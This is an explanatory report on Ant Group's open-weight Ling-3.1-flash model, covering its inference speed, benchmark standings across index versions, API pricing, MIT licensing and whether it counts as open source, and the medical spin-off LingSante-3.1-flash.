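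The server had to process only 24 per cent of the input, about 6,100 tokens, because the rest was cached. That works out at roughly 10,000 uncached input tokens per second. Without the cache, the first token might have taken about 2.5 seconds and the whole request more than 3 seconds.

Ant's figures don't include how many requests the server was handling at once. If it handled them one at a time, it completed only about 0.75 per second. The 3.28 milliseconds is a much better result if the server was handling many together.

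### Ant's throughput test

The other test measured how much work a server can get through. Ant used four Hopper GPUs, with an average of about 8,500 tokens in and 800 out, and set two limits on the delays. Half of all requests had to receive their first token within 3 seconds, and 90 per cent of the intervals between tokens had to stay below 70 milliseconds. Under these conditions the server sustained about 1.36 requests per second, which means

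$$1.36 \times 800 \approx 1{,}090 \text{ output tokens per second,}$$

or about 270 per GPU. At a constant load, that would be almost 118,000 requests a day, or about 39,000 in eight hours.

The two limits are the slowest performance Ant would accept, so actual delays were probably shorter. At the limits, an answer would take 3 + 800 × 0.07 = 59 seconds, and the server would have about 80 requests in progress at any time. On H20-3e GPUs, those requests would take up only about 13 GB of the roughly 54 GB of memory that the weights leave free on each GPU, so the server was probably limited by speed rather than memory.

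The type of GPU makes a large difference. Reading 1.36 × 8,500 tokens per second takes about 580 trillion operations per second, not counting attention. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so this would be half the theoretical maximum of four H20s and about 7 per cent of that of four H200s. If Ant used H20-3e GPUs, as seems likely, and little of the input came from the cache, the result is close to what that hardware can do in practice, and H200s could do better. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more memory, and its memory is faster. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Chip comparison*, an H200 produced about three times as many tokens as an H100 at the same speed per user.

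### Why the two results don't combine

The figure of 305 tokens per second is the writing speed of one answer, while 1,090 is the combined output of all answers. Almost everything else about the two measurements differs too, so they don't show that the four-GPU server is faster.

| | Latency test | Throughput test |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 8 | 4 |
| Average input | 25,470 tokens | 8,500 tokens |
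| Average output | 224 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Input from cache | 76% | not given |
| Requests per second | not given | 1.36 |
| Time to first token | 604 ms (average) | under 3 s (median) |
| Interval between tokens | 3.28 ms (average) | under 70 ms (90th percentile) |

desigeek's *benchmarking oss llms* (2026) warns that a figure in tokens per second loses its meaning once the length of the texts or the number of simultaneous requests changes. Here both changed. The software settings may have been different as well. For Ling-3.0-flash, SGLang recommends speculative decoding when fast replies matter and turns it off for maximum throughput, because on a full server the cost of drafting and checking exceeds the gain. DSpark should reduce this problem by checking fewer tokens under load, but Ant may still have used different settings for each test.

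### Which requests would take longer

The latency test suits an agent or assistant that keeps returning to the same text and gives short answers. An organisation that sends a different contract with every request would have almost nothing in the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Performance per Dollar* similarly distinguishes replayed coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache, from tests with fixed-length inputs. Performance in the replayed sessions depends much more on how well the servers store and move cached text.

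The server would read very long new texts more slowly still. At 10,000 tokens per second, a million tokens would take 100 seconds, but this estimate leaves out most of the extra attention computation that longer texts need. If each MLA layer has 64 heads, comparing tokens with one another would take almost four times as much arithmetic as applying the model's parameters, and the eight-GPU server would take closer to seven minutes to produce the first token.

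Long chains of thought would add to the response time, and neither test had long outputs. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer would take 33 seconds at the speed of the latency test, or almost 12 minutes at 70 milliseconds per token. Turning the reasoning off for simple requests could save more time than any change of hardware. Fiction and open-ended conversation would also be slower than code, because the draft model predicts them less accurately.

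### Measurements by other users

As of early December 2026, no one outside Ant Group seems to have published a speed measurement of Ling-3.1-flash on a private server. Artificial Analysis measured about 210 tokens per second on the online service, which runs on unknown hardware.

Speculative decoding also sped up Ling-3.0-flash in a test outside Ant, on a much smaller machine. r0b0tlab's *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4* lists 33.5 tokens per second for a 4-bit version on a single GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, compared with 21.4 without speculative decoding. The software drafted one token per round and accepted it 73 per cent of the time, so each round produced 1.73 tokens on average. Each round also took about 11 per cent longer, so the model wrote only 1.57 times as fast. The test doesn't establish how fast the larger Ling-3.1-flash runs on Hopper GPUs.

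An organisation deciding how many GPUs to buy can rent a server for a day and replay a sample of its own requests, in their original order so that the cache works as it would in practice. It can then raise the request rate until the delays become unacceptable, to find how much traffic one server can handle and work out how many GPUs it needs.

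## How capable is it compared with other models?

Ling-3.1-flash is a strong open-weight model, though at least two others are stronger and the best closed models are well ahead. The main outside evidence is its score of 41 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model of almost the same size, scored 45 in the same month.

### What the index measures

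The index is a weighted average of a model's results on separate tests. Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve, so a score means little without its version number. 凤凰网科技 and other outlets reported the score of 41 in mid-October, when version 4.3 was current. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists ten tests in the October edition, 4.3.2.

| Test | What the model has to do |
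|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work through linked tasks in long office projects with thousands of source files |
| GDPval-AA | Produce work from professions such as finance, law and healthcare |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out routine processes in business software |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish technical jobs by typing commands |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems |
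| CritPt | Solve physics problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions that need knowledge and reasoning |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long texts |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer when it doesn't know |

Some of the scoring is strict. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an answer in GDP.pdf gets credit only if it meets every criterion, and a task in AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the model breaks a safety rule. A score of 41 therefore doesn't mean the model can do 41 per cent of ordinary office work.

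The index consists mainly of text tasks in English, so it doesn't measure how well the model works in Chinese, the language of most of Ant's customers. It is also a poor test of the million-token window, since the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf total 4,592 pages, or about 46 pages each (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Comparing scores across versions

Ling-3.1-flash's score is three points higher than the 38 Vercel lists for Ling-3.0-flash, but the two are not directly comparable because the tests changed. The 38 dates from August, when Artificial Analysis used version 4.1. On 4 September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy for the best models, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a newer Terminal-Bench, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.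 Only four of the ten tests in version 4.3.2 were in version 4.1 in the same form.

On version 4.1, Ling-3.0-flash was above the median for open models of its size but far from the top. Artificial Analysis lists scores of 50 for *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* and 57 for *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was especially impressed by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. He pointed out on his blog that it scored 52, one point less than two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

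Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaced version 4.3 on 27 October, twelve days after Ant published the weights. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. The scores of several cheaper models come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). Scores in the table are comparable only within the same version of the index.

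| Index version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (July and August) | GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 |
| | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 |
| | Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 |
| | **Ling-3.0-flash** | 38 |
| 4.3 (September and October) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45 |
| | **Ling-3.1-flash** | 41 |
| 5 (from 27 October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
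| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 32 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second among about 120 large open-weight models on version 4.3.2, where the median score was 19. Ling-3.1-flash therefore ranked third at best, but scored far above the median.

The same DeepSeek model's score fell from 45 to 32 in version 5. A similar fall would take Ling-3.1-flash to 28 or 29, about half Claude Opus 5.5's score. This is a rough guess, partly because version 5 no longer includes GDPval-AA, one of the tests on which Ant says its model does well.

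The gap between open and closed models also depends on the version. On version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind, but Moonshot had promised its weights and not yet published them. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

One possible reason is that 60 per cent of version 5 uses private questions or answers. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. But version 5 also gives more weight to long tasks in programming and science, and the closed models may be better at those. Either way, the small gap on version 4.3 is not a reliable sign that Ling-3.1-flash can nearly replace the best closed models.

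### Speed and price of the online service

Artificial Analysis measured the online service at 210 tokens per second, compared with 230 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a median of 78 for large open-weight models. At that speed, an 800-token answer takes about four seconds to write, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 48 seconds.

The online service is also cheap, with a blended price of 19 US cents per million tokens, according to 机器之心. Artificial Analysis usually calculates such prices by counting three input tokens for each output token. On that basis, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about 53 cents per million tokens, as it charges 30 cents per million input tokens and 1.20 dollars per million output tokens.

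By 5 November, Ling-3.1-flash cost 7.5 cents for input and 22.5 cents for output, according to *Ling 3.0 Tiny API Pricing & Speed*, a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex. That averages 11 cents, so the price seems to have fallen by about 40 per cent within weeks.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it writes many tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 210 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 140 million for large open-weight models, and cost 26 cents per task. The press reports on Ling-3.1-flash include neither its token count nor its cost per task. If it wrote the median 140 million tokens, they would cost about 32 dollars at the November price. DeepSeek's 210 million cost about 252 dollars, so Ling-3.1-flash would have to write about eight times the median for its output to cost as much.

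Ling-3.1-flash's price advantage is probably smaller for agents, because most of their input is repeated. DeepSeek charges 98 per cent less for input that its servers have already processed, while Ant's discount on Ling-3.0-tiny is 80 per cent. If Ant also offers an 80 per cent discount on Ling-3.1-flash, repeated input costs 1.5 cents per million tokens, compared with 0.6 cents from DeepSeek. A session with a million input tokens, 90 per cent of them repeated, and 20,000 output tokens would then cost about 2.6 cents with Ling-3.1-flash and 5.9 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That would make Ling-3.1-flash cheaper by a factor of 2.3 instead of almost 5.

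### How often does it guess wrongly?

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit this or make something up. AA-Omniscience measures both knowledge and the tendency to guess. If a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and $w$ wrongly, and declines the rest, then

$$\text{Omniscience index} = 100 \times \frac{c - w}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{n - c}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 50 of the other 60, so its hallucination rate is 83 per cent and its index is −10. The second gives only 15 wrong answers and declines 45 questions, so its rate is 25 per cent and its index is 25. The second is far safer to rely on, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

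The reports of Ling-3.1-flash's index score of 41 don't include a hallucination rate, and readers can infer little about that rate from the total score. In version 5 of the index, for example, avoiding wrong guesses counts for only 5 per cent of the score, so a model can lose at most five points for always guessing. An organisation that wants to use the model for medical or legal questions should test how often it hallucinates, including on questions that the supplied documents don't answer.

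### The tests that Ant emphasises

In its model card, inclusionAI describes the model's performance as strong on GDPval-AA v2.1, HealthBench Professional, FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and includes a performance chart. 机器之心 calls the results competitive. These descriptions don't establish how the model ranks against its rivals, but there is some outside evidence. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index included GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Artificial Analysis had to run both itself to calculate the model's score of 41. The index provides no outside check on the HealthBench Professional and FrontierSWE results.

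#### GDPval-AA v2.1

GDPval-AA is a test of office work. OpenAI published the original GDPval in 2025, with tasks that experienced professionals had written from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan for a patient. Such work rarely has one right answer, so Artificial Analysis compares the output of different models on the same task and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

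$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Under the previous version of the test, v2, Kimi K3 had a rating of 1,685, DeepSeek V4 Flash 1,558 and GLM-5.2 1,508, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These were the three best open-weight models on the test at the time. The formula implies that Kimi K3 would win about two-thirds of its comparisons with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A v2.1 rating for Ling-3.1-flash isn't comparable with these v2 ratings.

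To combine the Elo ratings with other results, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,558 becomes 53 per cent, and every 100 extra points add 5 percentage points. The result still measures only how a model does against other models, so a model can win most of its comparisons with work that an employer would not accept.

#### HealthBench Professional

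HealthBench Professional tests whether a model understands professional medical information and communicates it well. It follows HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. In the original, the model replies to a conversation about health, and doctors have written a list of criteria for a good reply to that conversation. Each criterion has a number of points, which is negative for mistakes. Another language model checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is then

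$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{highest possible points}}.$$

Suppose a reply earns 7 points for recommending emergency care and 3 for asking about current medicines, and loses 5 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that recommends emergency care and suggests the unsafe dose, but doesn't ask about medicines, scores (7 − 5)/10, or 20 per cent.

A good average can therefore include some dangerous replies. The test also measures written replies rather than what happens to patients. Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench Professional outside its index, so a result from it for Ling-3.1-flash would be a useful check on Ant's claim. Ant considers medicine important enough that it later built a separate medical model on top of this one.

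#### FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE tests whether a model can solve complex software engineering problems. It is easily confused with FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition that counts for 15 per cent of version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

FrontierCode compares Ling's rivals on 132 tasks from open-source projects. Its scoring estimates whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, so a change that works can still fail if, for example, it alters more code than necessary. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 25.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 25.5 and GPT-6 Luna with 25.2. 杨 reports that this was the highest score of any model with published weights. Ling-3.1-flash had published weights by then, so it either scored lower or wasn't in the ranking.

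#### Terminal-Bench 4.0

In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model works in a terminal, a window for controlling a computer with typed commands. A task might be to repair a faulty server or build a program from its source code. Software tests then check the result, and the model passes or fails.

Artificial Analysis uses 66 tasks, runs each three times and reports the share of successful attempts. With so few tasks, chance can move a score by several points. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 3.6 points if all 198 attempts are independent, and about 6 points if the model gets the same result on all three attempts at each task. A lead of two or three points on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

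DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 82.7 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version whose scores aren't comparable with those on 4.0.

#### Why the settings matter

On agent tasks, the score depends on both the model and its harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Ant ran Ling-3.0-flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Artificial Analysis' procedure and a standard harness called Terminus 2, which makes the result fairly easy to compare. For SWE-Bench, a set of tests in which models repair real software, Ant used a different harness, OpenHands, with prompts tailored to the test, and allowed up to 32,000 new tokens.

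Tailored prompts are legitimate, and a company that uses the model every day would probably write its own. But they can raise a score above what a customer gets with ordinary instructions, and make the comparison unfair if the other models had only a standard prompt. If Ant followed the same practice with Ling-3.1-flash, its Terminal-Bench result would be easier to compare with other models' than its FrontierSWE result.

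### Which designs do people prefer?

Design Arena ranks models by users' votes on their designs. A user describes a web page or a small game, for example, sees the versions different models made, and picks the best without knowing which model made it. A rating system similar to GDPval-AA's turns these votes into a ranking.

Ling-3.1-flash ranked third among open-weight models in four categories and slightly lower in two others, as 杨 reported on the day Ant published the weights.

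| Category | Rank among open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Data visualisation | 3 |
| Mobile apps (React Native) | 3 |
| 3D design | 3 |
| Games | 3 |
| Vector graphics (SVG) | 4 |
| Websites | 5 |

These results are good and consistent across quite different kinds of design. They also fit the Intelligence Index, on which at least two open models did better. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the models are. Under the Elo formula, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons, a difference few users would notice, while one with a 200-point lead wins 76 per cent. The ranking also leaves out closed models, so the model in third place could be much lower on a list that included them.

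People can judge at a glance whether a page looks good, but they are less likely to notice a wrong number in a chart, a form that fails on an older phone, or code that is hard to maintain. The rankings are therefore most useful to someone who wants a first draft or a prototype. Someone still has to check the numbers in a chart for a financial report.

### What did the extra parameters buy?

Ling-3.1-flash has 4.5 times the parameters of Ling-3.0-flash and scored 41 on the index, up from 38. It probably improved by more than those three points suggest, because the index became harder in the meantime. One sign is that DeepSeek's new flash model scored 45 in October, although its predecessor had scored 50 in the summer, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have released a worse model under a higher version number.

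Comparing each model's gap to a DeepSeek flash model is a rough way around this problem. Ling-3.0-flash was 12 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash on version 4.1, with 76 per cent of its score. Ling-3.1-flash was 4 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on version 4.3, with 91 per cent. By this measure, Ant closed much of the gap in less than three months. However, the comparison depends on a single rival, and some of the new tests may happen to suit Ling-3.1-flash better.

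Size is unlikely to be the only cause. Ant also changed the architecture and may have improved the training. One architectural change was to the ratio of KDA to MLA layers, which 机器之心 confirms is now seven to one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows how much architecture and training can matter. It has 552 billion parameters, about as many as Ling-3.1-flash, but uses only 16 billion per token instead of 25 billion. It still scored higher, with about a third less arithmetic per token, not counting attention.

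The small Qwen model beat Ling-3.0-flash by 14 points on the same version of the index, with less than a quarter of the parameters. This suggests that Ling-3.0-flash had room to improve without growing to 560 billion parameters. However, the Qwen model probably uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, which is five times as many as Ling-3.0-flash uses and slightly more than Ling-3.1-flash uses, so the comparison isn't evidence against larger models in general.

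AA-Omniscience's accuracy score would show more directly than its total score whether the extra parameters have restored the breadth of knowledge that Ling-3.0-flash lost.

Whether the improvement is worth the price depends on whether an organisation pays by the token online or runs the model itself. On 5 November, ModelIndex listed the older Ling-3.0-flash-VL at 6 cents for input and 18 cents for output, and Ling-3.1-flash cost only 25 per cent more. An organisation that already runs the older model well on a single GPU would need a better reason to switch, because Ling-3.1-flash needs four.

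### Demonstrations of long tasks

Demonstrations such as Ant's 20-hour rewrite of an image library show what the model can do when things go well, but not how often it succeeds.

Editors at 机器之心 gave the model a test that is harder to judge, writing a city-building game from scratch. They chose it because the game's parts depend on one another. For instance, roads affect how vehicles find their way, and population growth affects the economy. The editors intervened as little as possible. After about 26 minutes the model had a first version that ran, with a main menu, a sample city and basic systems for building and managing it. This was the first of three stages, and the article's headline mentions more than ten hours of continuous work.

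Building a playable prototype in 26 minutes is impressive, and far faster than a person could write one. But there are many public examples of city-building games, so the model could draw on a lot of existing code and designs. The test also doesn't show whether Ling-3.1-flash is unusually good at this, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and closed models weren't given the same instructions.

In their test of news selection, the editors also noticed that the model made two distinctions that are useful for a news desk. It distinguished a company's own test results from independent ones, and a model that had finished its initial training from one that the developer had released.

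The article opens with two editors' names and no sponsorship notice, but it is close to Ant's own presentation of the model, repeating the company's slogan and main selling points. The editors also ran the news test in a ready-made scenario on Ant's platform, and that scenario may have included instructions that helped the model.

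## What does the licence allow, and what has been built on the model?

The MIT licence lets anyone run, change, share and sell Ling-3.1-flash, even as part of a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice with every copy they pass on. The best-known model built on the weights so far is Ant's medical model, LingSante-3.1-flash. Ant calls the release open source, but it very probably doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because that requires much more information about the training than Ant has released.

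### What the MIT licence says

The licence is a few sentences long. It gives anyone who obtains a copy permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. The only condition is that every copy, or substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The developer provides the work "as is", without any warranty, and accepts no liability for damage.

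A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have to pay Ant, register or report how it uses the model. The licence requires a notice only with copies that the company passes on, so a bank that uses the model internally, or lets customers talk to it through a website, doesn't need to display one. A firm that sells servers with the weights installed has to include the notice.

The same terms cover retrained versions, so a company can train the model further on its own documents and then keep the result secret, sell it or publish it under stricter terms. Toolome's *LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools for biology, likewise says that the medical model's licence allows closed-source commercial use if the notices stay in place. Some other software licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish its source code under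 the same licence.

Under the disclaimer, a company that deploys the model can't make Ant pay if the model gives a customer bad advice or a court rules that the training text infringed someone's copyright. Several sellers of closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to cover copyright claims of this kind against their business customers. The MIT licence also doesn't mention patents or give anyone the right to use Ant's names and logos.

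Ant can release later models under different terms or remove the files from Hugging Face. But the licence has no end date and no clause that lets Ant cancel it, so people who already have a copy can very probably keep using the model and passing it on.

### How rivals license their models

Other Chinese developers also use permissive licences, with small differences. The table covers three open-weight models from early 2026.

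| Model | Developer | Licence | Main difference from plain MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | MIT | none |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | explicit patent licence; changed files must carry a note |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | modified MIT | very large products must display the model's name |

The Apache licence lets users use any patents that the contributors hold on the work, but anyone who sues over patents in the work loses that permission. A cautious legal department may prefer this to the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents. Moonshot's extra condition applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, and Alipay is among the few companies that large.

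Developers sometimes change their licence terms between versions, so the licences listed in the table may not apply to later models such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Is it open source?

Programmers write source code, which a computer usually turns into a file of machine instructions. People who have only that file can run the program but can hardly change it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, and access to the source code is central to it. The dispute is about what counts as the "source" of a language model.

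In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, change it and share it, all without asking permission. The developer has to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information must describe all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, and list where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

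| OSI requirement | Ling-3.1-flash |
|---|---|
| Freedom to use, change and share | yes, under the MIT licence |
| Parameters and settings | yes |
| Code for running the model | yes |
| Code for training it and preparing the data | no section on this in the model card |
| Detailed information about the data | a summary of the training content |

inclusionAI's model card explains at length how to run the model, but a summary of the training content is very unlikely to let anyone build an equivalent one. Most well-known open-weight models fail for the same reason. When the OSI tried out its definition, the models that passed came mainly from research groups, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral did not pass.

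There are good arguments for using the term more loosely. People who adapt a model almost always start from its weights, because training one of this size from scratch costs millions of dollars even with a complete recipe. The weights are therefore the form of the model that people change, as source code is for a program. The European Union's AI Act also has a less demanding standard than the OSI's. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if the licence allows people to use, change and share them, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. It doesn't require the full training code, or data information as detailed as the OSI's. Developers must still publish a summary of the training content, which may be why Ant's model card has one. A strict definition might also lead companies to publish less, because detailed lists of training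 data could invite copyright lawsuits.

Some free-software advocates consider even the OSI's definition too weak, because it lets developers withhold the training data. Without that data, outsiders can't check whether it included a benchmark's questions, or retrain the model without certain documents to see what changes.

The missing training data also makes the model harder to adapt. Training a model on one subject alone can make it worse at others, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training text. Ant can do that, but a hospital that downloads the weights has to put together a substitute, which may not be similar enough to the original.

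"Open-weight" is a more accurate term for this model than "open source". Users' legal rights are about as wide as they are for open-source software, but calling the model "open source" is misleading about what users can find out or reproduce.

### What Ant gains

Ant Group first offered the model online free for two weeks, then began charging for it and published the weights. On 5 November the price was 7.5 US cents per million input tokens and 22.5 cents per million output tokens. That is a quarter less than the 10 and 30 cents Ant set for Ling-2.6-flash in April, though the new model uses more than three times as many parameters per token.

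The online service probably earns Ant very little. The four-GPU server in Ant's throughput test completed 1.36 requests per second, or 4,896 an hour, with 8,500 tokens in and 800 out. At the November price, its hourly income would be

$$4{,}896 \times \frac{8{,}500 \times 0.075 + 800 \times 0.225}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \text{ dollars.}$$

Renting four H200s cost about 12 dollars an hour in 2025. Ant's costs should be lower, since its H20-3e GPUs are probably cheaper and a large cluster uses hardware more efficiently than a single server, but there still isn't much room for profit. If people put 100 billion tokens a day through Ling-3.1-flash, as they did with Ling-2.6-flash during its anonymous trial, Ant would earn about 11,000 dollars a day, or 4 million a year, which is a small amount for the owner of Alipay.

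Publishing the weights limits what Ant can charge, because any hosting company can offer the model without paying Ant. The American host DeepInfra already does this with the model's predecessor, *Ling-3.0-flash*. It charges 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 22 cents per million output tokens, almost exactly what the newer and much larger model cost on 5 November.

The larger benefits to Ant are probably indirect. Alongside Ling-2.6-flash, Ant Group announced LingDT, a commercial version sold through its subsidiary Ant Digital Technologies. A free model helps advertise such products, and companies may be more willing to build on a model they could keep running without Ant. Outside programmers also find and fix problems, as olka-fi did with the compressed version of Ling-3.0-flash. Ant also uses the models in its own apps. Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical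 AI Model*, describes this as a regular strategy in which Ant builds on its Ling models, deploys them to its many consumers, and then opens the weights to researchers.

According to 杨, Ant said its reason was to let more teams build the model into their own work. Caijing's *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026) has nearly identical sentences, so both outlets probably worked from Ant's announcement.

### The complaint about the delay

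Two days after the paid launch, Dobler (2026) objected in *Ling-3.1-flash: Wann veröffentlicht Ant die Gewichte?*, an article on the German site Dr. Web, that the open weights would only follow later.

The complaint is partly right. For two weeks, organisations that can't send their documents to an outside server, such as hospitals or law firms, couldn't test a model that Ant was already promoting for professional work. Organisations also had only Ant's promise that it would release the weights.

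But Ant can hardly have made money from the delay, because the service was free for nearly all of it.

### LingSante-3.1-flash, the medical version

Ant announced LingSante-3.1-flash on 23 November, less than six weeks after it published the weights of Ling-3.1-flash. inclusionAI describes the new model as designed for medical reasoning, healthcare communication, evidence-based research, and long medical tasks. It has the same size, context window and licence as Ling-3.1-flash.

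According to Faisal, Ant combined four kinds of training. In medical-mixed pretraining, the model continued learning to predict the next token, using data that included medical text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks, and the training strengthened behaviour that led to high scores. In distillation, it learned to imitate several "teacher" models, which is a common way to combine skills that developers find easier to train separately.

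The table has Ant's own results, as reported by Le Fil IA.

| Test | LingSante-3.1-flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 65.72 | GPT-6 Astra 64.18, Claude Opus 5.5 61.19 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 94.50 | 97.33 for a stronger rival |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 56.09 | Gemini 4 Argon 73.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 26.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2 |

LingSante does best on HealthBench Professional, where well-written replies to medical conversations score highly. It leads GPT-6 Astra by only 1.5 points, but that is impressive for a model anyone can download. LingSante is weaker on tests with a right answer. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, its score works out to 70 wrong answers on the standard 1,273-question test set, compared with 34 for the stronger rival. The gap is much wider on DxFiles, which, judging by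 its name, probably tests diagnosis of cases. For choosing a model to help with difficult diagnoses, the DxFiles result matters more than the HealthBench score.

inclusionAI's card for Ling-3.1-flash describes its performance on Terminal-Bench as strong, but LingSante scored only 26.5. Either the medical training removed much of the model's skill with command-line tools, or the card overstated the original model's performance.

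LingSante beat GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional and came fifth out of 23 configurations on the overall InclusionMed index, behind four closed models. These results are hard to reconcile with Ant's claim, reported by Faisal, that the model is second only to GPT-6 Astra. The claim that it is the best open model fits the index better. Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news outlet, calls InclusionMed a global platform for evaluating medical AI. Its name is so close to inclusionAI's that the ranking is hard to rely on without knowing who runs the platform.

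Faisal found only one outside result, a score of 23.3 per cent on an Artificial Analysis test of medical reasoning over long texts. Without other models' scores on the same test, it isn't possible to tell whether this is as poor as it sounds.

Ant claims much less for LingSante in its warnings than in its announcement. Faisal reports that, according to the model card, LingSante is for research and evaluation only, is not a medical device, and must not be used on its own as the basis for a diagnosis, prescription or treatment. Its output may be wrong, incomplete, outdated or unsupported by the evidence it cites.

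These limits don't appear in the MIT licence, which allows any use. A company that sold LingSante as a diagnostic tool would probably not break the licence, but it would have to meet each country's rules for medical devices, and it would have no warranty from Ant.

Yicai reports that Ant already uses the model in Afu, its health app, which has 150 million users and handles nearly 20 million consultations a day. If LingSante answered all of them and made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, it would make about 2,000 serious mistakes a day. Ant may have extra checks in the app. It plans to release more LingSante models, including some for safety guardrails, but an organisation that downloaded the main model in November had to supply its own guardrails.

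Ant released a second medical model on the same day, LingSante-3.1-air-VL, which accepts images. Despite the number in its name, it is based on the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.0-flash-VL, not Ling-3.1-flash, according to inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*. The model can interpret medical imaging reports, skin conditions and photographs of meals, and it needs far less hardware.

### Ling-3.2-flash

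Ant launched Ling-3.2-flash on 5 November. It has the same size and context window as Ling-3.1-flash, but accepts images and video as well as text. Ant promotes it for complex images, long agent tasks, 3D work and medicine. *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026) lists three results from Ant's comparison of the model with Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting.

| Test | What it covers | Ling-3.2-flash | Claude Opus 5 |
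|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | converting document pages into text, tables and formulas | 92.21 | 90.56 |
| ZEROBench (sub-questions) | difficult questions about images | 43.71 | 39.52 |
| Vision2Web | building websites from visual designs | 85.86 | 80.20 |

These are good scores for a cheap model, but Ant chose both the tests and the model to compare against. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. The lead on ZEROBench could also be due to chance, since the scores correspond to 146 and 132 correct answers out of 334 sub-questions.

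Ant doesn't appear to have published the weights of Ling-3.2-flash. Ant Ling's *Changelog* lists the model as available through a chat page and an API, with two weeks of free use. TechNode reported the same and didn't mention weights either. By 5 December, 30 days had passed since the launch, twice as long as Ant took to publish the weights of Ling-3.1-flash.

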